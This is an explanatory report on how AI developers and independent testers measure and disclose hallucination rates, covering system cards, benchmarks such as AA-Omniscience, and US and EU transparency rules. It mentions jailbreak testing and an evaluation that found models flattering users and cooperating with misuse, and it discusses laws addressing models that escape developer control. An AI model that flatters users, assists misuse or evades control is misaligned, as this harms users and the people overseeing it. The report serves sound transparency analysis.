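At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies pledged to publish a report with every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to include the safety evaluations and any "significant limitations in performance". Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. A strong tendency to guess seems like a significant limitation for anyone who uses a model to look things up. But the companies didn't pledge to publish hallucination rates, so Google could argue that a sentence about hallucinations is enough.

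When the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston called it meagre. His complaint in Fortune was about missing safety results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into helping with bioweapons, and not about factual errors. He suggested that the card was late either because Google hadn't finished testing or because it had decided to hold back results until a model reached all its users. Google was then calling Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", and it told Fortune that it would publish a fuller report once for each model family. This saves work, but customers who start using a model during the preview have to decide how far to trust it before the results come out.

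### Rates in xAI's announcements and cards

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has published a hallucination rate, but it did so in a product announcement. When it introduced Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it gave a rate measured on user queries. Like OpenAI's rate on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, this comes close to what customers experience, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

xAI's safety documents have a different focus. For xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published two months before that announcement, the company tested for abuse potential, "concerning propensities" and dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that could help someone do serious harm. It ran the tests on a near-final version of the model, so they may not describe the released version exactly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, is organised around malicious use and loss of control, with further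 tests on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Factual accuracy isn't among the subjects that xAI lists in its introduction.

The Grok 4.20 card does include MASK, but that test measures whether a model stays consistent under pressure, not whether its answers are true.

Grok 4.20 can also run as a single agent or as several working together. A hallucination rate for one mode might not hold for the other, since several agents might catch one another's mistakes or repeat them. Anyone reporting a rate would need to state the mode.

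A hallucination rate in a launch announcement reaches far more people than one in a system card, but a reader who compares only safety documents would miss it, as with the Grok 4.1 figure. A company also has less reason to repeat a measure from an announcement if the next result is worse. Companies can edit launch posts without logging the changes, as OpenAI did with its GPT-6 Astra post.

Companies don't always feature their good scores. An early version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of 26 models in an outside test covered by the AI Index, Stanford University's annual review of AI. Buyers would have been wrong to take xAI's silence as a sign of low quality, which is how Grossman and Milgrom expected buyers to interpret silence.

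### What the AI Index counted

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the broadest view of which developers report results on shared tests. It checked whether developers had reported results for seven well-known models on two lists of nine benchmarks each. The first list measures capabilities such as mathematics and programming. The second covers what Stanford HAI calls responsible AI, including bias, resistance to misuse and factuality. SimpleQA is the second list's only test of factual knowledge.

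| Model | Capability benchmarks with a reported result (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks with a reported result (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros mean only that a developer didn't report results on those particular tests. Google reported Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, but the list includes the original SimpleQA instead. xAI published a hallucination rate for Grok 4.1 on queries from its own users. OpenAI published false-claim rates for GPT-5.2, but the model's only mark is for StrongREJECT, the jailbreak test. Stanford HAI acknowledges that an empty cell doesn't necessarily mean a developer is ignoring the problem, because companies also run internal tests.

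Its main criticism is that companies rarely disclose these results on a common set of tests that outsiders can compare. Almost every frontier developer reports the same few capability scores, so a buyer can quickly compare two models on mathematics. Comparing models on factual errors means setting OpenAI's results on user-flagged conversations against Anthropic's results on niche questions and Google's accuracy scores. Stanford HAI found the same gap in its 2024 and 2025 reports. Its example of good practice on factuality is a company that runs tests such as SimpleQA and publishes hallucination rates with each model release.

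Meta reported three capability results and no responsible-AI results for Llama 4, which is most of the evidence about the company. Fortune reported in April 2025 that critics found the Llama 4 card about as thin as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 is now well over a year old, so both findings are weak evidence about Meta's newer models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek said in 2025 that an updated version of its reasoning model R1 hallucinated less than the original. This identifies the model used for comparison, but to use the claim, a reader would also need to know the task, the denominator and both rates. The AI Index table omits three other leading Chinese model families, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM, so it doesn't show what their developers report.

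*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the public documentation of 50 models out of 100 points, and xAI and Meta were among the best, at around 80. This is compatible with the AI Index's results because the two surveys measure different things. The Atlas gave points for describing the training data, intended uses, energy consumption and much else. Hallucinations were worth four points, so a developer that never mentioned them could still score 96.

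The survey's results on hallucinations support the AI Index. Each of the 50 models could earn four points, and together they lost 124 of the 200 available, or 62%. They lost more points only on deception, at 148. Mamirov and colleagues used three AI models to judge from search results whether the documentation was detailed, superficial or absent. Documentation that the search missed would have counted as absent, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. In a closer review of five leading developers' documents, they found that xAI concentrated on refusals, attacks and dual-use risks for Grok 4.1, while Meta's emphasis for Llama 4 included environmental footprint and safeguards.

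### What open weights add

Meta released Llama 4 with open weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. DeepSeek and the makers of Qwen, Kimi and GLM do the same with many of their models. A developer of such a model can fairly point out that customers can test it themselves instead of relying on the developer's claims.

Outsiders can also run quizzes on closed models by paying to send them questions over the internet. The advantage of open weights is that a downloaded copy stays the same. OpenAI reported two different rates for o3 on the same test four months apart, and readers couldn't tell whether the model had changed. With a downloaded copy, anyone can repeat last year's test on the same model, or run a new test on an old model to link the new test's results to earlier ones.

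Open weights also let people test a model on material they couldn't send to another company. A hospital could have a model summarise 500 of its own discharge letters and ask staff to check the summaries for invented details. If 10% of the summaries contained any, the sampling margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. The hospital would learn more about its own risk from this test than from any developer's rate. Researchers can also retrain the model, as Amatya and colleagues did.

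Releasing a model for download doesn't replace reporting its failures. Somebody still has to pay for the test, choose the questions and check the grader, and most customers won't. Outsiders also lack some of the developer's information. DeepSeek, for example, can see what people ask its chatbot and which answers they complain about, which nobody can learn from the weights alone. Unless the developer publishes the training data, outsiders also can't be sure whether it included the test questions.

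A hallucination rate measured on an open model's original weights also won't necessarily apply to hosted versions of the model. The developer's own chatbot can add web search, standing instructions and filters. Other companies that host the model often compress it to save money, which can change its answers.

A developer can release a model's weights without disclosing that the model is worse than its predecessor. Users then have to wait for someone else to test both versions and find the decline. OpenAI kept o3's weights closed, but it reported on the day of release that o3 hallucinated more often than o1.

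### Why a developer might not publish

Mamirov and colleagues give several reasons why developers document their models poorly. The work takes time and specialised staff, and detailed documents can help competitors. Separate teams often build, test and write about a model. There is no agreed standard for what to report, and few outsiders can check whether a document is complete. These reasons plausibly explain thin documentation in general, but some of them apply poorly to hallucination rates.

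A company that reports its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified also has its shares of wrong and unattempted answers, because the grader has to mark each answer as correct, wrong or not attempted. Cost therefore doesn't explain why a company would publish only accuracy, though it is a real obstacle for a small developer that has never run such a test.

The argument from competition is also weak here. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google gives safety and security as its reason for not disclosing details of the human-written data it buys for training. Even if that reason is sound, it applies to how a company makes a model. Rivals can't learn that from a wrong-answer rate, which they can measure themselves in an afternoon.

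The lack of a standard is a better excuse for not publishing a hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 72.1% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 91% of the rest, declining to answer the others. Its developer can truthfully report a hallucination rate of 25% of all questions, 26% of the questions it attempted, or 91% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. If one company publishes the 91% figure and a rival with a similar model publishes the 25% figure, the first will look far worse. A cautious company might prefer to wait until everyone uses the same measure. But it could avoid this problem by publishing the shares of questions its model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer, so that readers can calculate any of these rates.

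Publicity probably matters more than any of this. OpenAI's hallucination figures for o3 made headlines around the world, while Google's accuracy scores for models that also guessed a great deal caused much less alarm. A communications team could conclude that measuring and admitting a problem brings bad press, and customers would be worse off if companies disclosed less as a result.

The pace of releases may also play a part. Neon was the fourth Gemini model that Google released within weeks, and a careful test with human checks on the grader takes time. A company in a hurry will tend to finish the tests that could delay a launch, such as those for weapons and cyberattacks, and leave out those that only inform customers. The omitted tests matter more to someone deciding whether to let a model answer questions from patients or taxpayers.

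### The developers compared

"Not known" in this table means only that the answer isn't known. It doesn't mean that the developer published nothing.

| Developer and publication | Hallucination figure | Measure and test | Web search | Previous model on the same test | Worsening admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro results, December 2025 | Accuracy only | SimpleQA Verified; FACTS | Off for SimpleQA Verified; on for one part of FACTS | Yes, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None to admit: the reported scores improved |
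| Google, Gemini 4 Neon launch, November 2026 | "Lowest" rate, reported without a number | Internal tests on Antigravity | Not known | Not known | None: Google claimed an improvement |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 announcement, November 2025 | Yes | Hallucination rate on user queries | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 card, April 2026 | Not known | MASK, which measures consistency and not truth | Not known | Not known | Not known |
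| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | No SimpleQA result found by Stanford HAI | Other tests not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| DeepSeek, updated R1, 2025 | Claimed reduction | Not known | Not known | Compared with the original R1 | None: DeepSeek claimed an improvement |
| DeepSeek, V3.2 | No SimpleQA result found by Stanford HAI | Other tests not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
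| Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

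## What tests by outsiders show

An outside tester can put the same questions to every company's models and report the same measure for each. Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, a test Anthropic also uses in its system cards.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, it narrowed a contract law question to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when a programming language's documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than the subject. To make sure the questions were hard, the researchers also tried them on models from many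 developers.

The models answer without web search or other tools. Artificial Analysis instructs them to answer only if they are confident, and tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. An AI grader then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, on a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The researchers chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did.

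Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, its net score on a scale from −100 to 100, and a "hallucination rate". The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Partially correct answers count in the denominator but not as errors, so a model that gives a vague answer when it is unsure will have a lower rate than one that gives a precise wrong answer.

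Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the net score. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 models when the test came out in November 2025. Only three models scored above zero then, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8.

Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions, so developers could train on them, deliberately or not. Its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, compares scores on the public and private questions for 86 models. The average difference is 0.2 points, which shows no sign of a general leak, though a problem with one model might not show up in an average.

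### First for accuracy, 15th for avoiding hallucinations

When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a net score of 40, seven points above the previous leader. Artificial Analysis attributed the lead to the model's high accuracy, not to a low hallucination rate. *Behold Mythos!* reported that the model ranked 15th on hallucination rate.

Both rankings can be right because the hallucination rate leaves out every question that a model answers correctly. In figures that Artificial Analysis published in September, Fable 5 answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 63.6% of the rest, which is its hallucination rate, so it was wrong on 22% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much weaker model that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025, answered 16% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was also wrong on 22% of all questions.

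| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65 | 16 |
| Wrong | 22 | 22 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 13 | 62 |
| Published hallucination rate | 64% | 26% |

If asked all 100 questions, both models would give the same number of false answers, but Fable 5 would give about four times as many correct ones. Excluding partially correct answers, 25% of Fable 5's answers were wrong, compared with 58% of Haiku's. Haiku has the better hallucination rate, but users have more reason to doubt the answers it gives.

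Haiku's caution is useful in a product that runs a web search whenever the model declines to answer, because the search may fill most of the gaps in the model's knowledge. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for models that know less but are good at recognising what they don't know. With Fable 5, the same product would search far less often and pass on more wrong guesses than necessary.

Very small models can have the lowest hallucination rates. On an earlier version of the results page, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B first, with a rate of 1%. Judging by its name, the model has about one billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Artificial Analysis has found that larger open-weight models tend to be more accurate on this test, so MiniCPM5-1B probably answered few questions correctly and declined nearly all the others.

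### The newest GPT, Gemini and Claude models

In September, models from the three leading American developers had almost the same net score but behaved very differently. The figures come from Artificial Analysis's launch articles, including *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The wrong-answer rates, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, and the net scores for Sol and Fable 5.1 are calculated from the published figures.

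| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Error rate on questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 51% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 15% | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 92% | 21 |

The tie at the top depends on the one-point penalty for a wrong answer. With a two-point penalty, the scores would be 35 for Argon, 25 for Astra and 20 for Fable 5.1. A hospital has more reason than a quiz writer to use the higher penalty, because a wrong answer there can do more harm.

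In the text of its system card, OpenAI says only that Astra made "substantially fewer" errors. On the questions in the table, Astra gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher. OpenAI used a different test, on user-flagged conversations, so the improvement there may be larger or smaller.

In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Those figures imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. It still tends to guess when it doesn't know the answer, but this happens on fewer questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy among the models tested, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence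 Index* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives no hallucination rate in its text for Neon, the newest Gemini model. Google claims a low rate for Neon, but only in programming, so that claim can't substitute for a result on this test.

Argon's rate was 15% in September and is 4% now, at the same reasoning setting. Removing easy questions shouldn't have caused the fall, because Argon would have answered most of them correctly, and correct answers don't enter into the rate. Google may have updated the model, or Artificial Analysis may have changed the grader or removed faulty questions along with the easy ones. Without knowing the cause, readers can't tell whether Argon improved. Outside testers need records of versions and settings as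 much as developers do.

### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Vectara's leaderboard tests whether models invent details when they summarise a document, which AA-Omniscience can't show. Vectara sells software that businesses use to build assistants that answer from their own documents. For the leaderboard, it has models summarise news articles and uses its own AI model, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, to detect statements that the article doesn't support. In the results that Stanford HAI reproduces in the 2026 AI Index, the hallucination rates of the top 15 models range from 1.8% to 5.4%.

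Vectara has a commercial interest in hallucination because its customers need models that stick to documents and a way to catch those that don't. Other tests of the same skill would therefore be useful, but this interest gives Vectara no obvious reason to favour one developer's model over another's.

The two kinds of rate can differ widely, as they do for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental version, hallucinated in 5.3% of cases on Vectara's test, while DeepSeek V3.2 had a rate of 82% on AA-Omniscience. Vectara gives the model all the facts it needs, whereas Artificial Analysis asks for obscure facts from memory and leaves correct answers out of the calculation. Stanford HAI warns that the two scales aren't comparable.

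The rankings also differ. Vectara's top 15 includes several small models, such as one from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, but no GPT or Claude model. Staying close to an article depends more on adding nothing to it than on knowing a lot, so a model that adds helpful background from memory will do worse. A company that wants summaries of customer letters should give more weight to this ranking than to AA-Omniscience.

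A good score on short, clearly written news articles may not carry over to a long contract. Artificial Analysis works with Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, to run a harder test of document work made up of 120 private legal tasks. Graders check each piece of work against the source documents, and one material hallucination cancels all credit for it. This is closer to how a law firm would judge a memo that cited an invented clause.

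### From 22% to 94%

The most widely repeated outside figure is Stanford HAI's range of 22% to 94% for hallucination rates across 26 top models. It appears in the opening highlights of the AI Index chapter on responsible AI, in a paragraph about models' difficulty in telling knowledge from belief. Stanford HAI reports in the next sentence that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%. A reader would naturally assume that both findings come from the same test.

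The two figures come from different tests. The range comes from AA-Omniscience, as Stanford HAI explains several pages later. The fall in GPT-4o's accuracy comes from KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions that test, among other things, whether a model can recognise that someone holds a false belief. GPT-4o did well when the belief was true but much worse when the user held a false one. This fall isn't a hallucination rate, though it shows a real weakness, for instance in a model that advises patients with mistaken ideas about their illness.

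The 94% figure is for gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Like Gemini 3 Flash's 91%, it is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. At that rate, a model with 20% accuracy would be wrong on 75% of all questions, and one with 80% accuracy would be wrong on 19%. Artificial Analysis picked questions that are hard for leading models and turned off web search, so the range doesn't describe everyday use.

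Stanford HAI says a lower hallucination rate implies that a model is more knowledgeable or better at detecting its own uncertainty. Only the inference about uncertainty is safe, because Claude 4.5 Haiku had the second-lowest rate of the 26 models, at 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

The range does support the conclusion that models differ enormously in how often they guess. But the models in the chart date from early 2026 or before, and both ends of the range may have moved since. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is already far below the bottom, though it was measured on a revised set of questions.

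### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a report on its tests of the other's models, both titled *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Rivals are unusual outside testers because they have the skill and computing power to do the work well and little reason to flatter each other.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and several of its own models for hallucination by asking them factual questions without web browsing. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI took this as a sign that the models recognised their own uncertainty, but also reported low accuracy on the questions they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and hallucinated more. Anthropic's report concentrated on other behaviour in OpenAI's models, such as flattering users and cooperating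 with misuse, so it has no matching hallucination results.

A model that declines 70% of questions can't be wrong on more than 30% of them. In its system cards, OpenAI reported wrong-answer rates of 46% and 51% for o3 on SimpleQA. So the caution that OpenAI criticised for limiting the Claude models' usefulness also spared users many false answers. OpenAI's admission that its rival's models hallucinated less is more convincing than the same claim would be from Anthropic.

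Three months later, Artificial Analysis (2025) found much the same pattern, attributing Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates and OpenAI's position mainly to high accuracy. By September 2026 the pattern had reversed. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A buyer who chose Claude for its caution in 2025 and upgraded without checking would have got a model that guesses much more often.

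### Which model answered?

Outsiders usually test a model through the developer's own service, and they can't always tell which model is answering. In Anthropic's apps, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 answers questions that Fable 5's safeguards flag. Testers who use the developer interface get a refusal instead, unless they turn on the handover to Opus, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

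Artificial Analysis turned the handover on, and Opus 4.8 took over on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions, or about 540 of the 6,000, so Fable 5's published score is partly another model's. But leaving the handover off would have distorted the hallucination rate more. Suppose the safety filter had turned all 540 questions into refusals, which the grader would count as not attempted, and the results on the other questions had stayed in the same proportions. Accuracy would have fallen from 65% to 60%, and the hallucination rate from 64% to 49%. Fable 5 would have appeared better at declining questions it couldn't answer, even though the filter had caused the extra refusals.

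Vals AI, another testing company, published results both ways. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 56% when refusals counted as failures, a drop from second place to 94th. Publishing both is the best solution, because the first figure applies to customers who have the handover and the second to those who don't. Anthropic can adjust the safeguards at any time, so either figure may go out of date without a new release.

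The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic requires users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation would have had to hand over its secret questions. Any private test sent through a developer's interface carries some risk of exposing its questions. Testers can avoid this risk when they can download a model and run it on their own computers.

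A test of election advice led to a similar dispute about what had been tested. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a study, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, of how seven chatbots answered practical questions about voting in the November 2026 American elections. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or out of date. The figure was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Microsoft's Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

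Anthropic replied that part of the test had gone through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The objection is fair because a voter would use the app. But the nonprofit reported comparable results on the web version, which suggests that any missing safeguards don't explain much of Claude's error rate. Microsoft replied that it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections. If so, the October figure no longer describes Copilot, though the study may have contributed to the improvement.

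A high score for general knowledge would have been a poor guide here, because voting rules vary from place to place and change between elections. A model can reproduce last year's rule perfectly and still send someone to the wrong polling station. This narrow test is more useful to an election office deciding whether to recommend a chatbot than a ranking based on 6,000 questions about other subjects.

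### What each side can measure

Outsiders can't see what people ask a chatbot in private or which answers they complain about. They can write realistic questions, as in the voting study, but they can't calculate how often the product is wrong across all its users. OpenAI came close to publishing that figure for GPT-5. Outsiders also depend on developers for access to unreleased models. No independent tester could evaluate Claude Mythos 5 when it launched, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners.

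Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 before their release with Anthropic's cooperation, and it has launched another benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind. A tester that needs early access has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks. Even so, Artificial Analysis stated plainly in its September launch article that Fable 5.1 hallucinated more than Fable 5.

That result is a rare direct check on a developer's figures, because Anthropic also ran AA-Omniscience on the same underlying model. It confirmed Anthropic's account of how the model had changed. Both found that the new model answered more questions correctly than its predecessor but also gave more wrong answers, leaving the net score about level. Artificial Analysis measured a rise from 63.6% to 72.6%, which is too large to be chance because each rate is based on about 2,000 questions.

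Anthropic reported a net score equivalent to 57 for Mythos 5.1, 14 points above the 43 that Artificial Analysis' figures give for Fable 5.1. Anthropic used only the public questions, but this probably explains little of the gap, because public and private scores hardly differ on average in the current version of the test. The safeguards on Fable 5.1 probably explain little of it either. Even if Opus models had answered 9% of the questions, as with Fable 5, a 14-point drop would require them to get most of those questions wrong and Mythos to get most of them right. Differences in the grader, the instructions or the reasoning setting are more likely causes.

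The only tester to run both Claude and GPT-6 Astra found them level, but a reader who compared Anthropic's 57 for Claude with Artificial Analysis' 43 for GPT-6 Astra would conclude that Claude was well ahead. Outside results are therefore better for choosing between companies. Developers' figures are more useful for tracking one company's models over time and for learning about failures that outsiders seldom test, such as inventing the contents of a missing attachment.

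## What laws and reporting standards ask for, and how to judge a disclosure

Only a developer can report how often its product is wrong in ordinary use. The main AI transparency laws in the United States and the European Union don't require developers to publish that figure or any other hallucination rate for a general-purpose model, and neither does the US government's guidance for agencies that buy AI. These rules do require developers to document their models, and some of the required information ends up in system cards, but most of what the public sees under them concerns catastrophic risks.

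| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What developers provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A report on each new frontier model; the largest developers add a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The public |
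| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties began on 2 August 2025; the European Commission's power to fine began a year later | Technical documentation, including evaluation results | Regulators, on request; companies that build on the model get a narrower set |
| EU code of practice for these models | Published in July 2025; voluntary | A standard documentation form and, for the most capable models, a safety report | Mostly regulators |
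| US budget office memo M-26-04 | Agencies had until March 2026 to adopt it | A usage policy, a model or system card, user guidance and a way to report bad answers | The agency buying the model |

### California and New York

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces and any restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators took part.

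The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. An invented court case or a wrong drug dose for one patient falls far below that threshold.

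A developer can comply with California's act by putting the required information in a system card. System cards are therefore now partly legal documents, but the hallucination section is still voluntary, and OpenAI could have left it out of the GPT-6 Astra card without breaking the act. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic lists the act and the EU code among the regimes its compliance framework covers, and describes the framework as a set of procedures for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The card's factual tests don't belong to that category.

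SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Publishing a false hallucination rate would probably not breach this ban, but it could breach ordinary consumer law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Neither state's definition of an incident covers ordinary factual errors, so a developer that found its new model was wrong twice as often as the old one would not have to report that as an incident.

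### The European Union

The EU requires more than either state, but most of it goes to regulators rather than the public. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation that covers how it tested the model and what the evaluations found, and must give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. The public gets a summary of the training data.

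Companies that build products on the model come in between. A bank that uses a language model in its customer assistant is entitled to documentation that gives it a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The bank could reasonably argue that it can't understand those limitations without knowing how often the model makes things up. But the act doesn't list a hallucination rate among the required items, so the developer could reply that a general warning is enough.

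The code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the model characteristics that developers should consider as possible sources of systemic risk. Developers must then decide whether the tendency contributes to a large-scale harm. They must always assess four such harms: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could examine hallucination for this purpose and report the results only to the AI Office, because the code calls for a public summary of the safety report only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

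Article 15 of the act comes closest to requiring a published error rate. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who qualifies for public benefits. Their providers must state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. These go to the organisation using the system, so an employer would get a figure even if applicants didn't. The duty falls on whoever supplies the hiring tool, so a supplier that builds on someone else's language model will have to measure the accuracy of the finished tool, not just quote a score for the underlying model.

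Providers were originally due to meet these requirements from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. Providers should check which date now applies to their product. Article 15 doesn't specify the denominator, the number of test items or how to check the grader, so two providers could both comply with figures that can't be compared.

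### Buying AI for government

The US Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04 in December 2025 to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in government AI. The order requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts, and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. These requirements come close to requiring that models abstain when they should.

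The memo doesn't turn that principle into a number. At a minimum, agencies must obtain the developer's acceptable-use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad answers, and a model, system or data card. They can also ask for more information, such as evaluation results, where the intended use justifies it. Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot to answer eligibility questions. If it accepts a card with one general sentence about hallucinations, it will have the required document but won't know how many claimants will get a wrong answer.

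The agency can still demand a rate in its contract. Government buyers have more leverage than almost any other customer because they can make payment depend on the rate and require the developer to test the model on the agency's own questions. One large contract could produce a more useful disclosure than any of the transparency laws, though the public might never see it.

### When a published rate ends up in court

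A developer that publishes a rate takes on some legal risk. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a company whose software summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that its figures were probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine. It agreed that when it advertised such a figure, it would either explain the figure's meaning and calculation method or have an independent auditor support the claim.

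A rate that low is very hard to establish. If a tester checks n independent items and finds no errors, the upper end of the 95% range for the true rate is approximately

3 ÷ n

To show that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. If the checkers had missed even a few severe hallucinations, the claim would have failed. Finding none in 3,000 summaries would have supported a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, which might still have impressed a hospital.

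The conditions of a test can also make an accurate figure misleading. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the commission, the company had built the tool's model for academic writing, and independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text. A hallucination rate measured with web search on could mislead customers in the same way if the developer advertised it for a product without search.

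These cases concern advertising that made products look good, so they give a developer a reason to define its rate and describe the test, but little reason to hide a bad result. A warning can even help in court. In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had seen OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and he soon found that the answer was false. The judge relied partly on those warnings and on OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors. She also gave other reasons, including that Walters had suffered no damage, so the decision doesn't show that a warning alone would be enough.

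Publishing a test result can also hurt a company by proving that it knew about a problem. A patient harmed by a false answer could cite the system card to show that the developer had measured the error and released the model anyway. Omitting the result offers limited protection, because in an American lawsuit the patient's lawyers can usually demand the company's internal test results. A company that left a serious regression out of its system card would then have to explain both the regression and the omission.

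The suits that eight US state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026 concern safety more than factual accuracy. Tech Policy Press reported that the states allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Most of the alleged harms, such as encouraging delusions, have little to do with factual error rates, with the exception of an allegation that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI could answer that allegation by citing its published health scores and warnings, and the states could reply that few parents read a system card. A disclosure that only specialists see is a weak answer to a claim that the company misled the public.

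### What voluntary standards measure

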